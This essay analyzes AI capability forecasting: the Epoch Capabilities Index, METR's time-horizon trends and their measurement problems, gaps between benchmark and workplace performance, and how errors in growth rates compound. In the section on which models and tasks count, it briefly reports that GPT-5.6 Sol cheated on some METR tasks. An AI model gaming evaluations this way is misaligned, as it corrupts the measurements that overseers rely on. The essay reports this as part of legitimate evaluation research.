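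Replacing a saturated benchmark also breaks the trend line. Suppose that in year 6 of the example, researchers introduce a test with the same slope as the old one, but on which a model needs an ability of 8 to get half the questions right. A model that scores 95% on the old test scores 5% on the new one, so a chart that always shows the most popular benchmark drops by 90 percentage points when it switches tests, although AI hasn't got worse.

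If we have one model's scores on both tests, however, we can work out how much harder the new test is. The model's log-odds are 3 on the old test and −3 on the new one, a difference of 6. Each unit of ability adds 1.5 to the log-odds on either test, so the new test is 6/1.5 = 4 units harder. We can now put results from both tests on one scale and see steady progress across the change of tests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

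The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends this idea to dozens of tests. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. As models improve, scores rise steeply around that point if the questions are all about equally hard, and more gradually if they range from easy to hard.

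A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The gaps are tolerable because models can be compared indirectly. An early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common, but models from the years between them can share benchmarks with both. To strengthen these links, the researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

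The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

In their December 2025 results, the abilities of frontier models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The increase was roughly linear, and the method didn't force it to be, because the fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. Release dates still matter for calculating the rate. Measuring only from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives 1.05 units in 29 months, or 0.44 a year, which is just below the interval.

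Ho and colleagues also compared models' abilities (C) with METR's time horizons and found that the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), a fairly close fit (R² = 0.85). By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every 4 months, though the paper's main text gives 5.

Progress on the index has probably sped up since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic has advanced about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.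 The current ECI also uses a different scale from the December paper, so its yearly gains aren't comparable with 0.55.

An acceleration in an index may also cover fewer skills than it appears to. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have concentrated their training. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test in which models had no external tools. However, that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

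### What the index assumes

The main assumption is that a single number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and adopt it for simplicity. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If companies put more effort into programming, an index with many programming tests will rise faster than one with fewer.

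Even so, a single number predicts much of the variation in benchmark scores. The fitted model accounts for an average of 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The index therefore seems to summarize broad progress reasonably well, but to predict poorly how a particular model will do at a particular kind of work.

Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, which shows that these tests are hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty. The estimates improve only when models start to succeed, so the top of the scale is always somewhat provisional.

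The basic formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the floor and faulty questions lower the ceiling. Combining benchmarks doesn't remove these errors, but it does reduce the influence of any one test, as long as the others still distinguish between the models.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI can combine many kinds of benchmark because it isn't tied to human working time. METR's method needs tasks with known human completion times, and by early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that were long enough.

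### How METR's suite ran out

If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in METR's suite, METR has to estimate the model's 50% horizon by extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

In January, METR (2026) tried to add headroom with Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's February progress report (2026) already described the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated".

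The effect was clearest in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 13 months of progress. The range also extends much further above the estimate than below it, as expected when a suite has many tasks that are too easy for a model and few that are too hard.

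Errors in the tasks' lengths can push such estimates too high. If some tasks are assigned the wrong length, some easy ones are counted as long and some hard ones as short, so success seems to decline more slowly with length than it does. For a model whose horizon is near the longest tasks in the suite, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out no change or a cut as large as 60%. A 30% cut removes about half a doubling. Because it would apply mainly to the newest models, it would also make the trend less steep.

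METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, an error in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The warning about horizons above 16 hours came on 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. That was the last model METR added before it replaced the suite. Someone who looked only at the chart that summer could easily have mistaken the lack of new points for a pause in AI progress.

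### The longer tasks of November 2026

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of time. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a single 100-hour task would require 400 hours, about a sixth of all the human time in the original study, and some of those attempts might fail.

The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November uses both timed human attempts and estimates of difficulty. The estimates let METR measure stronger models, but they make the trend depend more on how well experts can judge the length of tasks that few people have been timed doing.

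An error in those judgements that grows with task length would distort the measured growth rate. Suppose time horizons really double three times in a year, and experts judge the short tasks correctly but think the longest ones take twice as long as they do. The measured horizon would double four times, so it would appear to grow by a factor of 16 instead of 8.

Growth could instead look too slow if stronger experts attempt METR's harder tasks. Those tasks would then seem shorter than if the people who attempted the easier ones had done them. ErnestScribbler identified this as the only bias in the human times that could change the doubling time and couldn't be tested with the public data.

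The new open-ended tasks can be too hard to show progress. In one that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. This task is far from saturated, but it can't yet support a forecast, because a model that is close to producing a useful design gets the same result as one that is far from it.

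## Whether a trend on test tasks carries over to real work

Longer tasks let METR keep measuring, but most people who share its chart care about what it means for jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion holds only if progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. When METR announced the trend in March 2025, it warned that the best models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

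### Level gaps and rate gaps

Suppose AI has a time horizon of 16 hours on test tasks but only 2 hours on real work, and the test-task horizon doubles every 4 months. If the real-work horizon also doubles every 4 months, it stays at one-eighth of the test-task horizon, which is a level gap. If it doubles only every 8 months, there is also a rate gap, and real work falls further behind.

| Time horizon | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years |
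|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Real work, level gap only | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| Real work, rate gap | 2 hours | 5.7 hours | 16 hours |

If there is only a level gap, real work stays exactly one year behind the tests. A forecast from the test trend then has the right growth factor but a date that is a year too early, which anyone who knows the size of the gap can correct. If the test horizon is k times the real one and doubles every d months, the delay is d × log₂ k, which here is 4 × 3 = 12 months. If horizons doubled every 7 months, the same eightfold gap would mean a delay of 21 months, so a level gap causes a shorter delay when progress is faster.

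If AI's time horizon grows more slowly on real work than on tests, the delay between the two keeps growing. AI reaches 16 hours on real work two years after it reaches 16 hours on tests, but the delay at 128 hours is three years. Over two years, the test horizon goes from 8 times the real one to 64 times, so shifting the forecast by a fixed amount can't correct for the difference.

Today's horizons are the same in both cases, so even a careful comparison of tests and real work at a single date can't show which kind of gap exists. Finding out requires measuring both on at least two dates.

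### How real work differs from test tasks

METR's tasks come with the information needed to do them, while employees also draw on earlier conversations and their knowledge of a project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours would therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. AI agents usually lack this background too, so they compare less well with experienced staff than their time horizons suggest. If the advantage of experience stays at the same ratio as AI improves, AI's time horizon relative to experienced staff will be shorter but will grow at the same rate.

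Goals are also vaguer in real work. A test task states what counts as success, and a program checks the result. Someone who asks for a better search page may not know what they want until they see a draft, and it may take months to learn whether customers like the new page.

Slow and unclear feedback also affects training. Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A computer can quickly check most programs and mathematical answers, but the method is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes about choosing a new research direction.

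If AI improves faster on test tasks than on real work, the most likely cause is probably that training speeds up progress most on the tasks that are easiest to test. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

METR says in its January note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Ordinary work also includes tasks that may stay out of reach for much longer, so AI could improve more slowly across a whole job than on METR's tasks.

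### Messier tasks, stricter grading and other fields

In August 2025, METR published a comparison of automatic grading with holistic grading, in which a person judges whether the work is good enough to use. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to add to the project without further work. Common faults included too few tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

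METR describes this as a substantial drop in performance. The drop is good evidence that automatic grading can overstate how useful an agent's work is, although 18 tasks are a small sample. But the study covered one model at one time, so it can't show whether AI is only less capable at real work than on test tasks or also improves at a different rate.

In the original time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, such as those with unclear feedback or a changing environment, but improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. This is consistent with agents being worse at real work than at test tasks but improving at a similar rate on both. However, even the messier tasks in the suite were tidy compared with much real work.

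When METR applied its method to benchmarks in other fields, it found exponential trends there too, but the time horizons differed widely. METR reports that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A gap that large equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months of growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Tesla's self-driving software improved unusually slowly, with only about 0.6 doublings a year, a growth factor of 1.5.

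A time horizon may not make sense for some kinds of work. SWE-Lancer is OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, and a job's price should roughly reflect how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa, who wrote the January note, still doesn't know why. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, there is no clear job length at which it reaches 50%, so there is no horizon to extrapolate.

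The judgement-heavy tasks that METR added in November 2026 are even harder to grade automatically. One of them was to design an evaluation, and no model produced anything useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are ordinal, so they show improvement but can't give a growth factor to compare with the one for time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

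### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also draw evidence from the work their own staff give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, used an AI agent to classify whether researchers' requests succeeded. Human working times were estimates, and the analysis left out requests with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention.

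In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail often on much shorter tasks, because being able to do some long tasks doesn't mean it can do most of them.

OpenAI's November update, which has the same main title, counted tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough calculations that treat every task in a group as taking the geometric midpoint of the group's range (2.8 or 5.7 hours) and draw METR's logistic curve through the two resulting points.

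| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The implied 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. On METR's tests, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

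The 80% figures are much less reliable because they refer to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, but the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

Changes in what researchers delegate can also distort the trend. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both kinds of task, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to four fifths of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 68%, even if the agents had not improved.

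Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. This figure counts requests, so it doesn't show how often Codex succeeded. OpenAI likewise cautions that its comparison between March and October doesn't isolate changes in capability.

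Google's published conclusions are more about the pace of research than the length of tasks. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it does find that AI is automating some parts of that work, with people still involved.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which Naam takes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

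Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. The rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates gives 16 minutes, so Naam's figure for OpenAI is plausible. The curve in the AI 2027 forecast gives ratios of 111 and 114.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare estimates for the same models. The ratios of 133 and 177 compare the best AI available with what OpenAI and Google use internally, and that difference in models seems to make them about four times as large. One reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, which could help explain the larger ratios but not the smaller ones. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so Naam can't check whether its models do better on internal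 work.

Another reply is that the index may not be the right measure. The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are conversions, not direct measurements by METR. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 107 to 160 hours. METR's previous suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A small error in the conversion could therefore become a large one for the most capable models.

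The two sides also define success and task length differently. METR gives agents tasks designed to be possible, but an employee may ask for something that can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument, and they could have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed only 80% of the time. Excluding those requests would raise the implied October horizon at OpenAI from 16 minutes to 44 and shrink the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold.

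Much of the remaining gap could come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between newcomers and people familiar with the code could account for most or all of a 12-fold gap. That difference would still matter to an employer with experienced staff, but it would affect the level of the time horizon, not its growth rate. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months if both horizons double every 3.6 months.

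Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more damaging to extrapolation. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. The March and October success rates also suggest a growing gap. They imply that the horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 at 50% success and 1.3 at 80% over those seven months, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would give a factor of about 3.8. The gap would therefore have widened by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 3 at 80%.

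This is some evidence of a gap between the two rates, but it comes from one company over seven months, and the tasks may have changed in that time. The larger estimate of the gap also depends on the less reliable 80% figures. The smaller estimated gap could disappear if researchers gave agents somewhat harder work in October than in March.

Researchers can avoid that problem by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning each person an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model fine-tuning script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

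The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one measures a speed-up in human work and the other measures growth in a time horizon. The pilot also used only one task, whose result a computer could easily measure. But if METR repeated the experiment with vaguer tasks and each new generation of models, it could track progress on realistic work without relying on whichever tasks employees happened to delegate.

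## How a small error in the rate compounds

Even on METR's own tasks, nobody knows the growth rate exactly, and an error in it matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. If a quantity y starts at y₀ and grows at a constant rate g, then after T years

ln y = ln y₀ + gT

where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who mistakenly uses g + ε gets a logarithm that is too high by εT. Converting back from logarithms, the forecast is too high by a factor of exp(εT). The error in the logarithm grows in proportion to T, so the error in the quantity grows exponentially. A mistake that doubles a one-year forecast multiplies a three-year forecast by eight.

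### Three years at either end of METR's interval

In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of models released since 2023 doubles every 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October, gives an updated estimate of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at the middle and at each end of the updated interval.

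| Years ahead | Doubling every 158 days | Every 129 days | Every 104 days | Fastest divided by slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 130 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 1,480 | 12 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 18,000 | 192,000 | 64 |

A horizon of 16 hours would grow in three years to about 1,950 hours, or roughly one working year, at the slow end of the interval, and to almost 12 working years at the fast end. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months), which is well inside the interval. But three years at that pace means 1,000-fold growth, nearly three times as much as at 129 days.

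A forecast can go wrong this way in little more than a year. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set a median forecast of 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster, and an 80th percentile of about 40. If the horizon instead doubled every 129 days from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it would reach about 43 hours by the end of 2026. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative.

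### Why dates move less than levels

The same interval matters much less for predicting when AI will reach a given horizon. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a working month takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That would take about 12 months at 104 days per doubling and about 18 months at 158 days.

The time needed to reach a target is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so a doubling time that is 50% longer makes the wait 50% longer, however distant the target is. But the percentage error in the predicted level grows with the length of the forecast, because the growth rate is in the exponent.

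The gap in months does grow as the target gets further away. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take between 24 and 36 months, a range of one year instead of six months.

Because growth is so fast here, the forecasts differ less in when a given level will be reached than in the level on a given date. On a logarithmic chart, the slow and fast forecasts are two steep lines that start from today's horizon, so they can be far apart vertically but close together horizontally. When growth is slow, the dates differ more than the levels. An economy growing by 3% a year will be only 6% larger after three years than one growing by 1%, but it will double in about 23 years instead of 70.

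People who use METR's trend to plan for a specific capability can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about the rate than people who want to know how capable AI will be in 2029. Both still have to assume that growth stays exponential.

### How trends in other technologies have held up

METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the AI's attempts at them. The intervals show how much the estimate might change with a different set of tasks, but they don't account for AI improving faster or slower over the next few years than it did over the last few.

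Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a formula that includes this possibility and tested it on the costs of past technologies. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount, μ, plus a random shock, nₜ, with standard deviation K. This makes it a random walk, so the gain from a good year is permanent and later progress starts from there. With an ordinary trend line, costs would be expected to return to the line after a good year.

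To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average of the last m yearly changes and assume it will continue. The forecast error then has two parts:

- The forecaster doesn't know μ exactly. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.
- New shocks accumulate. Each year adds K² to the variance, which gives K²τ.

The total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m). The new shocks contribute more of it until the forecast horizon exceeds the length of the record, after which the error in the average rate contributes more.

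The forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same few years, which adds uncertainty. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is then larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). Six years of data give five yearly changes (m = 5), so the expected squared error doubles.

For the test, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. For each possible starting year, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

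The errors grew with τ at about the predicted pace, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula implied. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A version of the model with autocorrelation matched the errors well. Forecasts also became more accurate with more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record they tested in detail. This suggests that rates of improvement in these technologies were fairly stable.

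The sample somewhat favours extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using the full records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. For example, they dropped nuclear electricity because its cost had risen.

Predicting costs from production instead of time doesn't seem to avoid the errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares time trends with experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. When the time trend predicted too much progress, the experience curve usually did too, and by a similar amount.

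### AI's short record

METR's trend for models since 2023 covers about three years. With m = 3, the variance of a three-year forecast is K²(3 + 9/3), or 6K², and half of it comes from not knowing the average rate. The factor that accounts for estimating K has a denominator of zero when m = 3, so the expected squared error isn't finite.

Measuring AI more often doesn't solve this. With quarterly data, m and τ are both 12, but each step has only a quarter of the yearly variance. The forecast variance is (K²/4)(12 + 144/12), which is still 6K². Data from more AI models helps to estimate K and average out measurement errors, but under these assumptions only a longer record improves the estimate of the underlying average rate.

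The trend since 2019 covers about seven years, which reduces the variance of a three-year forecast to 4.3K². To turn that into a range, we need a value for K. Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improved fastest were the most erratic, and they fitted this relationship in two ways. At the long-run growth factor for time horizons, 3.6 a year, the two fits give K of about 0.6 and 1.0.

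The central forecast is then 48-fold growth over three years, with a standard error of a factor of 3.5 or 8 in either direction, depending on the fit. A 95% range would extend by a factor of roughly 12 or 60 either way, and autocorrelation would widen it. METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023 extends by a factor of only about three or four either way over the same period.

These numbers are rough. DNA sequencing, the fastest improver among the 53 technologies, got about 2.3 times cheaper a year, so applying the relationship to time horizons extrapolates well beyond the data. Time horizons also aren't costs and may be less erratic than the relationship suggests. Still, METR's interval covers only part of the uncertainty in a forecast, and anyone who projects its two ends forward should expect the actual time horizon to fall outside the projected range more than 5% of the time.

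### Start dates and short windows

Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the average rate depends only on the first and last observations, so the start date can matter a lot. METR's January estimates put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 719 minutes.

The horizon doubled about every 138 days measured from the March version, a growth factor of 6.3 a year. It doubled about every 108 days measured from the November version, a factor of 10.4. Starting from the later version makes the three-year forecast more than four times as large, even though the horizon barely changed in the eight months between the two. A regression line is less sensitive to any one model because it uses all of them, but METR's own estimates also depend heavily on the starting year.

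A forecaster could try using only data from after the pace changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on Epoch's capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both measures suggest that progress sped up that year, but they give different dates and sizes for the change. Starting at the change also leaves less data for estimating the new rate.

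Growth rates measured over very short periods are especially sensitive to an error in a single data point. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gives a doubling time of about 135 days for that year so far, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Less than eight months of 2025 had passed, enough for only 1.7 doublings at that rate. If the estimate for the last model were half its true value, the corrected doubling time would be about 85 days, and if it were twice its true value, about 325 days.

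Farmer and Lafond's results support using the longest record available, but only if the underlying rate is stable. If AI progress did speed up in 2024, including older models makes the estimate more precise but pulls it towards a pace that no longer applies. For forecasts of a year or so, the recent rate is probably the better guide. Over longer periods its imprecision matters more, so it makes sense to calculate the forecast with both the recent rate and the long-run rate.

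### Which models and tasks count

METR's January trend is based on only 11 frontier models, down from 17 on the old suite, because METR re-estimated fewer models. METR also warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, since it doesn't have the capacity to test every release.

Including more models could change the slope. GPT-5.4 came out a month after Opus 4.6 with a horizon of 5.7 hours, less than half that of Opus 4.6. A line through every major release would therefore end lower than one through only the record-holders. Both lines are valid, but the first measures how fast typical new models are improving, and the second measures how fast the best AI is improving.

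Sometimes it isn't clear what horizon a model has. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. If growth is measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, these horizons would give doubling times of about 158 days, about 117 days and at most 99 days. METR considered none of the three horizons robust.

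A few tasks can also shift the newest data point. In March 2026, METR recalculated horizons without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions were public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing five machine learning research problems, at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

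The estimated horizon also depends on the curve that METR fits to successes and failures. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The doubling time is less sensitive to these problems because the trend spans many doublings. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times. Cutting the last estimate by 40% removes about 0.7 of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly a tenth, from 138 days to 153. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* similarly finds doubling times between 121 and 130 days with several ways of fitting the success curve.

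### Errors in human task times

The human task times behind the trend are noisy. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they seem, because unusually high values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. But when METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

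METR's analysis also treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from only a few attempts or was estimated because nobody completed the task. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, allowed for that uncertainty and found that the confidence intervals for the time horizons widened by 14%. But even the systematic error that moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

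This is reassuring about the measured trend, but even a 10% error in the doubling time compounds. At 129 days per doubling, growth over three years is about 360-fold. If the true doubling time is 10% longer, growth is about 210-fold, and if it is 10% shorter, about 690-fold. A 2.3-fold error in today's horizon stays 2.3-fold however far ahead the forecast goes, and it shifts every date by about five months. For forecasts more than four or five years ahead, the 10% error in the doubling time changes the predicted level more than the 2.3-fold error does.

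## Constant and rising growth rates

Even a perfectly measured growth rate gives the wrong forecast if the rate later changes. Some AI forecasters expect time horizons to double faster and faster, and that assumption can change a three-year forecast far more than a 10% error in today's doubling time.

### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and a single jump

In exponential growth, the proportional growth rate, g, of a quantity y is constant:

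dy/dt = gy

The solution is y = y₀e^(gt), where y₀ is the starting value. The quantity doubles every ln 2/g units of time and can become enormous, but it is finite on every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the proportional rate rises as the quantity does:

dy/dt = ky^(1+ε)

Here k and ε are positive constants, and the proportional rate is ky^ε. If ε is 1, for example, the rate doubles whenever y doubles. Dividing both sides by y^(1+ε) and integrating gives y^(−ε) = y₀^(−ε) − εkt, which rearranges to

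y = y₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/ε), where t* = 1/(εky₀^ε)

As t approaches t*, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero and y rises without limit. This means y reaches infinity on a definite date, which never happens with exponential growth.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by t*. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before that date and turn the curve into an S-shape. They consider hyperbolic growth possible in principle if AI speeds up its own development, but nobody knows when the frictions would take over. A forecaster can use a fitted hyperbolic curve for the years in which it gives plausible values, but shouldn't treat t* as the predicted date of any event.

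The growth rate could also jump once, from g₁ to g₂, and then stay constant. If the jump happens at time b, then for later dates

y = y₀e^(g₁b + g₂(t − b))

On a logarithmic chart, a one-time jump in the growth rate appears as a straight line followed by a steeper one. A new training method might cause such a jump by making every later year of progress faster. Growth after the jump is exponential again, so capability never reaches infinity.

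### Doublings that each take less time

AI forecasters usually describe a rising rate by saying that each doubling takes a fixed share less time than the last. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the first n doublings take

T(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

When r is less than 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds T/(1 − r). If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.1, or 40 months.

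This is another form of the hyperbolic equation, in which each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. A 10% reduction therefore corresponds to an ε of about 0.15. The table compares this curve with constant doublings and with doublings that each take 10% longer than the last.

| Growth after | Each doubling 10% longer | Every doubling 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
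| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 6.7 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 years | 31 | 64 | 415 |
| 3 years | 107 | 512 | 3.8 million |

On the fastest curve, each doubling takes a tenth of the time left before the limit. After three years, a doubling takes 12 days, much less time than it takes to train and release a frontier model, so the curve is probably no longer realistic by then, well before it reaches infinity.

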